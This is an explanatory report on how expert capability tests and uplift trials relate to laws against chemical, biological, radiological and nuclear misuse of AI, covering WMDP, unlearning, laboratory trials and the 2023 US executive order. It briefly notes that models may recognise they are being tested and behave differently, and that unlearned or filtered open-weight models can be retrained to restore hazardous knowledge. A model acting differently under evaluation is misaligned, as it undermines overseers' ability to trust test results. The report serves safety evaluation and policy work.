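# Expert tests and legislation against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of AI

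## The argument that expert tests and laws need each other

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can kill or injure very large numbers of people, and states have restricted them by treaty and criminal law for decades. General-purpose AI models add a newer worry, because a model that can teach chemistry or correct a laboratory procedure may also help someone who wants to hurt people. In response, specialists in weapons, biology and AI have built tests that measure how much a model could help, and legislators have written rules for the developers of these models.

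The research organisation Convergence Analysis linked expert tests to legislation in the last chapter of its *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024), a survey of AI law in the United States, the European Union and China as of May 2024. It wrote that tools and proposals that draw on expert knowledge of both CBRN hazards and AI engineering are "likely to be a crucial complement to legislative and ...". Its three examples were an "early warning system" for AI-aided biological threats that OpenAI was developing, a question set called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from the Center for AI Safety, and a policy proposal by several research organisations on governing biological design tools. The first two are measurement tools and the third is a policy paper, so Convergence Analysis used "complement" loosely.

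The same chapter called current and near-future law "wholly insufficient". The EU and China had no binding requirements specific to models that could enable CBRN weapons. The 2023 US executive order on AI had several sections on the subject, but most of them required agencies to study it. Convergence Analysis based its verdict on where models were heading, and conceded that two early experiments, by the think tank RAND and by OpenAI, had found the models of the time no more useful to an attacker than an ordinary internet search.

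*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller version of the argument a year earlier. It called for a process for setting safety standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce compliance. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine whether and how a developer released a model. The argument has continued as governments have passed laws. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommended stronger testing alongside governance of models, and said agencies should be able to check claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

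### Four hazards and what limits an attacker

Convergence Analysis uses the standard definitions of the four classes of hazard. Chemical hazards are toxic substances, from warfare agents to industrial chemicals. Biological hazards are toxins and infectious agents such as bacteria and viruses. Radiological hazards are materials whose ionising radiation harms health. Nuclear hazards involve fission or fusion, which can release enormous destructive energy. A radiological device spreads contamination without a nuclear explosion.

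The main obstacles for an attacker differ by type of weapon. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states produce in large guarded plants. For a radiological device, it is mostly getting access to a dangerous radioactive source. Chemical weapons require regulated materials and equipment as well as skill. Know-how probably matters most for biological weapons, and evaluators have given them the most attention.

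Know-how comes in two kinds, though. Some of it is information that a person can read. The rest is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working in a laboratory. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, sort the obstacles to a biological attack by stage and find that information is the main barrier only at the planning stage. After that the barriers are physical materials, order screening, tacit knowledge and operational difficulty. They write the chance of a completed attack as a product:

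P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of passing one stage after passing all the earlier ones. If three stages had chances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, to use invented numbers, the product would be 0.004. A model that doubled the first chance would double the product to 0.008, and the attack would still fail more than 99 times in 100. How reassuring this is depends on how many people try and whether the model also helps at the later stages. Anterola and colleagues also warn that a simple product understates the risk wherever an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage.

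A legislator can therefore learn little about one class from a test result in another. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), staff of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write attack plans in all four classes, with and without a model. They confirmed a material benefit from the model only in the radiological class. This result is awkward because the field has mostly tested biology, although someone with a better written plan would still need to obtain radioactive material.

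### Uplift, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

Gupta and colleagues measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Even if a model's output looks alarming, it gives no uplift when it only repeats a textbook the person already owns.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, list three common kinds:

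- Automated tasks, such as a question set with known answers.
- Red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to draw harmful output from a model.
- Uplift trials, which compare people working with a model to people working without it.

Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they test only the model. Uplift trials, which are slow and expensive, measure how much a model helps people. The two methods can give quite different impressions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Most of the uplift studies it reviews found little or no effect, though a more recent one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks.

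A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or government must act. Pannu and colleagues want thresholds fixed before the test, each with its own mitigation, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable. This was rare in March 2024, when two of the twelve developers they surveyed had published thresholds for biological risk and six had published nothing about how they tested for it. Later that year, leading companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation.

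The mitigations are mostly safeguards, measures that prevent misuse of a capable model: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who has access. Capability and safeguards need separate tests because a model's harm depends on both. To reflect this, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from a model that anyone can reach through the developer's servers, then multiply it by an exposure factor for the actual form of release. Public access counts as 1 and access for vetted customers as less than 1. Open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model and strip out its safety features, can count as more than 1.

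### What weapons law already forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and forbids states from helping anyone else do so. Member states must write both bans into national law. In the United States, it is a federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and a parallel provision covers chemical weapons. Another federal provision punishes anyone who distributes instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or who teaches a person they know is planning such a crime.

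These rules cover weapons and materials held for a hostile purpose, and they depend on what a person knew or intended. A developer that releases a general-purpose assistant doesn't make a weapon and normally doesn't know which users mean harm. A user who builds a weapon with the assistant's help already commits a crime, and a developer that knowingly helped a plotter could be committing one too. But these rules don't limit how capable a model may be at release, or specify what its developer must test beforehand or which filters it needs.

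The gap is narrower for specialised systems. Anderljung and colleagues think that existing law should already cover anyone who deliberately builds a narrow model to find, say, highly toxic compounds, and that legislators should urgently amend it where it does not. General-purpose models are a harder case because their dangerous abilities come mixed with useful ones and may be unintended.

Weapons law has one direct but unhelpful effect on AI testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study how AI assists weapons development, or who publish what they find, risk breaking national security laws or the two conventions. They often use harmless proxy tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Existing law therefore constrains the people who test models more directly than those who release them.

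### Four things "complement" can mean

*A law compels testing.* Without one, a developer chooses whether to test, how thoroughly to do it and what to publish. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of certain powerful models to report their red-teaming results on biological weapons. A duty to test achieves little until experts have devised a useful test. This is the least demanding of the four relations, because a rough test is enough as long as regulators treat its results as rough.

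*A test result can trigger a legal duty.* Companies' own safety frameworks already require them to add protection if a model crosses a threshold. Legislators have mostly avoided relying on such results. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), regulators have used training computation as a proxy for capability. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the US order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Computation is an attractive measure because a developer can count operations before a model exists. A capability score depends on who ran the test and how skilfully, and a developer facing costly duties has reason to prefer a low score.

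*A test makes a vague legal term specific.* The executive order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could end up "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to CBRN weapons for non-experts. Gupta and colleagues had to decide questions such as what counts as substantial and who counts as a non-expert before they could run their study. Their non-expert in biology has passed at least one relevant college-level course but has not finished a degree in the field. In their scenarios, the goal is to cause 100 or more casualties. They count uplift as material when it is statistically significant and of meaningful size, and the experts who grade the plans do not know which participants had access to the model. A regulator could borrow these definitions but would also be accepting the judgements behind them, and a study of people with no training, or of graduate students, might well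 come out differently.

*A test checks whether a required safeguard works.* This kind of test examines a filter, an identity check or a monitoring system rather than the model's knowledge of virology. Anterola and colleagues needed figures of this kind for their exposure factors in the cyber domain, but found no measured ones and used their own estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many safeguards against biological and chemical misuse have not been thoroughly tested. If a statute requires adequate safeguards but nobody tests them, a developer can comply by writing a document.

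### What would count against the argument

Tests might be too weak for laws to rely on, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that many are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes the existing uplift studies as too sparse and too inconsistent in method to inform policy with confidence. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk but concluded that the evidence was too thin, partly because most tests cover planning and some laboratory knowledge, and few cover the later stages. They also quote Anthropic's admission, from April 2026, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

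There is also little evidence outside the tests to check them against. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risks as limited, with the evidence coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. With so little real-world exposure, a regulator cannot tell whether a high test score predicts harm.

This weakens the argument most where a test score is supposed to trigger a legal duty, and much less where the law only requires developers to test and report. The effect also depends on who has the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with stronger safeguards without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out, and OpenAI called its step precautionary. A statute could adopt the same rule and apply the duty unless the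 developer shows that the capability is absent. Inconclusive tests would then lead to more protection, but the filters would also block some legitimate scientists' work.

Laws that prevented misuse without any capability test would also be evidence against the argument. Computation thresholds are a weak example, because their proponents treated them as stopgaps. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computation as an initial way to identify models, and expected better data and algorithms to make it less useful. The executive order's lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, was to apply only until officials had defined technical conditions. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders is a stronger example. It controls materials, so it can stop a dangerous order whether or not a model helped the customer. Pannu and colleagues support screening but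 think it is insufficient, because once dangerous designs are public, they are available to people and countries that ignore the screening rules.

The argument that tests need laws is complicated by the fact that companies have acted on test results without a statute forcing them to, as in the precautionary releases of 2025. Anterola and colleagues describe a less reassuring case from cyber security. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI judged that the model had crossed a published threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's scaling policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had listed cyber attacks as a category, with a threshold to be set later, but Anthropic removed the category in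 February 2026.

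## Question sets on dangerous knowledge and the 2023 US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the WMDP question set appeared the following March. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) cite the order in the opening sentence of *The WMDP Benchmark* and offer their questions as a public way to measure the dangers the order described. Companies and government bodies were already building tests, but most were private and covered only a few specific attack scenarios. The order also needed public measurements because some of its central terms described capabilities that had no agreed measure.

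### The order's definitions and deadlines

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. This one used the Defense Production Act, an older statute on industry and national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses across many contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The first example listed is lowering the barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts, in the clause quoted earlier. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

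Anyone with access to a model can count its parameters. To apply the condition about dangerous tasks, an official would need a test and a pass mark, and would have to decide how much modification counts as "easy". "Lowering the barrier" is harder still to assess, because it requires measuring uplift.

The order directed agencies to build some of the missing tools. NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, including those in biosecurity. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools, which had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. These tools also had to assess the capabilities that AI systems were likely to have in the near future.

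The Commerce Department, however, had only 90 days to impose the reporting duty, about six months before the guidance was due. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A developer that had run no such tests had no results to report. The interim wording also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the definition covered all four classes. Until Commerce set technical conditions, the order's computation thresholds determined which models were subject to the duty.

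Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise this arrangement in *The LLM Mirage* because the order was motivated by effects, such as CBRN misuse, but its trigger was an input. They are right about the trigger. The definition also included a condition about dangerous tasks, but officials could not yet apply it.

### Building WMDP

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. More than half (1,987) are on cybersecurity, 1,273 are on biology and 408 are on chemistry. None are on radiological or nuclear topics. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The contributors came from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and more than a dozen universities.

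The question writers started with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

Publishing test questions on how to build weapons could help people build them, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science, specialised knowledge such as expert-level virology, and information that someone could use directly in a weapon. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests the middle level. Its questions cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, components of it, or closely related facts. They serve as a proxy because Li and colleagues assume that a model with one kind of knowledge probably has the other.

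Experts then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed them all. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information.

Li and colleagues tested their assumption that the public questions could stand in for more sensitive ones by using 122 biology questions they had filtered out and kept private. A small model called Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. After the researchers deliberately removed much of its biological knowledge, it did similarly badly on both. This is reasonable evidence for the assumption, but it comes from only one small model. Because both sets consist of written questions, the results also provide little evidence about whether a high-scoring model could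 help someone in a laboratory.

### Unlearning and what it did to scores

Li and colleagues also wanted WMDP to help developers make models safer. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and a user who gets around the refusal can reach it. "Unlearning" tries to remove the knowledge itself. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss with two parts, which in simplified form is:

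L = ‖h′(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α·‖h′(ordinary) − h(ordinary)‖²

Here h stands for the original model's activations at one layer and h′ for the adjusted model's. The first part pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by a number c, so that later layers can make little use of them. The second part keeps the activations on ordinary text close to what they were, and α sets the weight of this part. The hazardous text for biology was research papers, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The method never used the WMDP questions, so a lower score could not come from the model learning to get those questions wrong.

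Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity on three open-weight models. They left chemistry out because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, and guessing would score 25. "General knowledge" is MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
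| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

General knowledge changed little overall, but the loss was larger in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of the general exam fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. A virologist or vaccine researcher would find such a model much less useful. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the reduced model and approved researchers the full one, which requires the developer to verify who its customers are.

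The removal was also reversible. An unlearned model's score recovered when the researchers trained it further on cybersecurity text. They conclude that RMU does not protect open-weight models, because users can do this training themselves. It is more useful for a company that keeps the model on its own servers and applies unlearning last.

The order's definition covered models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks. An open-weight model with a near-random WMDP score could still have met that condition if modest retraining brought the knowledge back. An official would therefore have needed WMDP scores both at release and after an attempt at retraining.

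WMDP fitted the definition poorly in other ways. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 82.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry, but the order gave no figure for "high levels of performance", and Li and colleagues proposed none. Zephyr-7B answered nearly two thirds of the biology questions correctly, but with about 7 billion parameters it was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. WMDP scores also don't measure how much a non-expert gains from a model, so Convergence Analysis overstated the tool when it said that WMDP measured how far models can lower the barrier to CBRN hazards. It also noted in 2024 that no one had yet adopted WMDP or the other proposals it listed.

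### The Homeland Security report and the revocation

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people develop CBRN weapons. The department also had to recommend how to regulate or oversee the models concerned, including any requirements for safety evaluations. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed a 24-page report in late April 2024, according to MeriTalk, and the report became public in late June.

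Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that wide access to advanced AI could make malign actors better able to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* adds that the report linked this risk to limits in existing US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement. According to Digital Policy Alert, the report also found that developers had set up internal evaluations and red teams, but that their approaches varied. This would have made it hard for officials who received the results under the reporting duty to compare different companies' models. The report imposed no duties on developers. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, presented it as a source of longer-term objectives and a guide to possible later policy.

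President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in an order that also cancelled others issued by President Biden. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28*, the official notice to Congress, notes that a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015 and only amended by Biden's order, remained in effect. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order. The reporting duty therefore lost its legal basis at once, while the agencies' other work faced a review and did not end automatically.

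The Homeland Security report was already public, and the government's model-testing office at NIST continued under a new name, CAISI. WMDP did not depend on the order and remained available to anyone. A 2026 executive order includes several tasks similar to those in the 2023 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but its cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary government oversight of advanced models and do not require licensing or advance clearance.

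Gupta and Reddie think that vague definitions make AI rules easier to abandon. Their example is the export framework that Commerce issued in January 2025, which used training computation to decide which models to restrict. Within four months, Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had specified which misuse the rule should prevent, nobody had to show that the misuse had become less likely. This may well be true of the export framework, but it probably explains less about Executive Order 14110, which was revoked in a broad rollback of the previous president's policies. It is hard to believe that a better benchmark would have saved the order.

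### Harder tests

WMDP was losing its value for a different reason: models had learned the answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found WMDP largely saturated by June 2025, meaning leading models scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly tell them apart. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks Ho and Berg compared. Two years later, models scored clearly above the experts on most of them.

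The same happened to the biology tasks in LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse designed to measure whether a model can assist a biologist. In one part, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

SecureBio, which had also contributed to WMDP, built the Virology Capabilities Test around problems that arise when a virology experiment goes wrong. Many questions combine text with images, and the questions often depend on tacit knowledge. The writers tried to choose problems that matter in real laboratories and whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions within their own sub-fields.

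Leading models soon outperformed the experts. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists at this kind of troubleshooting. The experts' average score was so low that a model could beat it and still get many questions wrong, so the test could still separate stronger models from weaker ones in mid-2025. AI systems have advanced a good deal since then, and this test may now be approaching saturation too.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. They think this may be because WMDP's main purpose was to help researchers study unlearning. Even so, the newer test does not involve a human user. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a clear description and a good photograph may be of little use to a novice who cannot tell which details to describe.

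In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to measuring uplift. They object that existing question sets reward correct answers without measuring whether a model adds anything to ordinary sources, treat all attackers as equally skilled, and neglect the parts of an attack that are not biological. Their benchmark for bacterial threats has 1,010 open-ended prompts, chosen partly because they are hard to answer with conventional searches. In a pilot on one unnamed open-weight model, 15 specialists rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how readily a user would accept them.

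Open-ended answers have no fixed key, so a model cannot do well just by picking the right letter, but judging them takes a lot of labour. Each specialist received between 200 and 400 answers, and a developer that releases a new model every few months would have to repeat the exercise each time or rely on older results. The experts also only predicted how useful an answer would be, since no novice tried to use one.

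### Reading high and low scores

Question sets saturate partly because of the features that make them convenient. The questions stay the same while developers keep improving their models. Much of WMDP tests textbook knowledge, which language models learn most readily from large amounts of text. Public questions may also end up in a later model's training data. SecureBio's harder questions delayed saturation somewhat, but any fixed set has a maximum score.

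Saturation matters more because a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues warned from the start that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Sceptics also stress obstacles outside the model, especially hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which question sets barely test.

Li and colleagues reply in part that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce the physical obstacles, and that some knowledge helps a person overcome them. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to suitable facilities, and that expert virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other barriers. These are good reasons to take a high score seriously, but the score still does not measure uplift. Ho and Berg similarly find no strong evidence in the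 existing tests that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they think the precautions Anthropic took with its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were largely justified.

A low score is in principle more informative than a high one. If a model cannot answer questions about the relevant science, it probably cannot teach that science to an attacker. This holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. Elicitation requires suitable instructions, time to reason, access to tools and a version of the model that does not refuse. In the WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and took the most probable of the four answer letters as each model's answer. This method avoids refusals but gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, so it could underrate a current model that depends on long reasoning.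 Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in normal use.

An official who receives a low score from a developer therefore needs to know how the developer obtained it. Ho and Berg found that companies often did not say what elicitation they had used or whether it was sufficient, although these details seem unlikely to help an attacker. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran biological evaluations. A reporting duty with the interim wording of Executive Order 14110 would have revealed any tests such companies had run, but would not have required them to run any.

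WMDP outlasted the order, but a WMDP score would not have helped officials for long in deciding which models needed closer attention. If they had written a particular score into the definition in the spring of 2024, nearly every leading model would probably have passed it by the summer of 2025. The order avoided this mistake by having Commerce set the technical conditions and update them regularly. Officials could then have replaced a test that had become too easy with a harder one, provided that someone kept writing harder ones. The order lasted less than fifteen months, too short a time to find out whether the arrangement worked.

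## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Unlike question sets, uplift trials include human users. Their published results range from no detectable help to a fourfold improvement, and much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks researchers assigned.

### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually novices, since an expert might succeed without help. They randomly assign the participants to two groups, called arms. Both arms can use the internet, but only one can use an AI model. Random assignment makes the arms likely to start with similar skills, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

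The task has to resemble weapons work without being dangerous, so participants write a plan or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure. Graders should not know which group each result came from. The researchers should also choose their main outcome in advance, because anyone who checks twenty outcomes afterwards will probably find one that looks impressive by chance.

Let a be the share of people who succeed with the model and b the share who succeed without it. There are two ways to express the uplift:

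Absolute uplift = a − b

Relative uplift = a ÷ b

Absolute uplift is more useful than relative uplift for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. For example, a hypothetical rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% is a threefold relative uplift but adds 2 successes per 100 attempts, while a rise from 50% to 65% is a 1.3-fold relative uplift and adds 15. A ratio measured on a harmless task also may not hold for a harder one.

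### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published the two early experiments that Convergence Analysis relied on. Gupta and colleagues summarise both. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

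As part of its work on an "early warning system", OpenAI ran a study with 50 experts and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, while others had only the internet. GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which is a questionable trade-off in an early warning system.

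Anthropic ran a similar trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants worked on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with 8 to 10 people in each condition. Those with only the internet scored 25%. According to Gupta and colleagues, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, or roughly 63%, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios are very imprecise because the groups were so small, but the trial was part of the evidence behind Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Opus 4.

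All three trials graded text, and before 2026 the only published tests of laboratory work were pilots with about ten people or fewer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

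Together, the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The other two were a warm-up with pipettes and a measurement of RNA. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous.

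Participants received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. One group of 76 people could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other group, of 77, could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had produced them, and the team had publicly registered its main outcome measure before the trial began.

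That outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. The completion rates below, in per cent, come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Cell culture | 69 | 55 |
| DNA assembly | 16 | 18 |
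| Virus production | 18 | 12 |
| RNA measurement | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 7 |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21.

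Because so few people finished, the team later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. Under this model, access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. These results deserve less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers turned to the model after the main result proved uninformative. They also describe success on a single task, while someone building a virus would have to succeed at every task.

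### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The number 1.96 belongs to a test at the 5% level that looks for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 belongs to 80% power. The laboratory trial had about 76 people per arm and a baseline b of 0.066. Setting a to 0.22 gives:

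n = 7.84 × (0.172 + 0.062) ÷ 0.0237 ≈ 77

So the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true completion rate with models was at least about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues used a test that looks only for improvement, which lowers the figure to about 20% under the same approximation, still three times the baseline. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

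The researchers had expected far more people to finish. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters guessed 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more finishers in the arm with models would have put it ahead.

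The finding of no significant difference therefore does not rule out uplift, but it is evidence against very large effects. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. An official could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but could not rule out that they doubled the success rate.

### Wrong advice from the models

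The result was lower than many people expected from models that beat virologists on written questions. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this view.

The models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, measured how much this mattered in one task, DNA assembly. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of participants who had models. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. A person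 can do this entirely at a computer, so a model should be good at it.

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the correct pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that poor bench work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. If the rate is calculated from those 29 instead, 41% succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper estimate, since some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest.

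This matters for forecasting because a newer model can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach someone manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. It would still need human participants, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published yet.

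Part of the problem was also how participants used the models. Two in five people in the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped a model diagnose what was wrong. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

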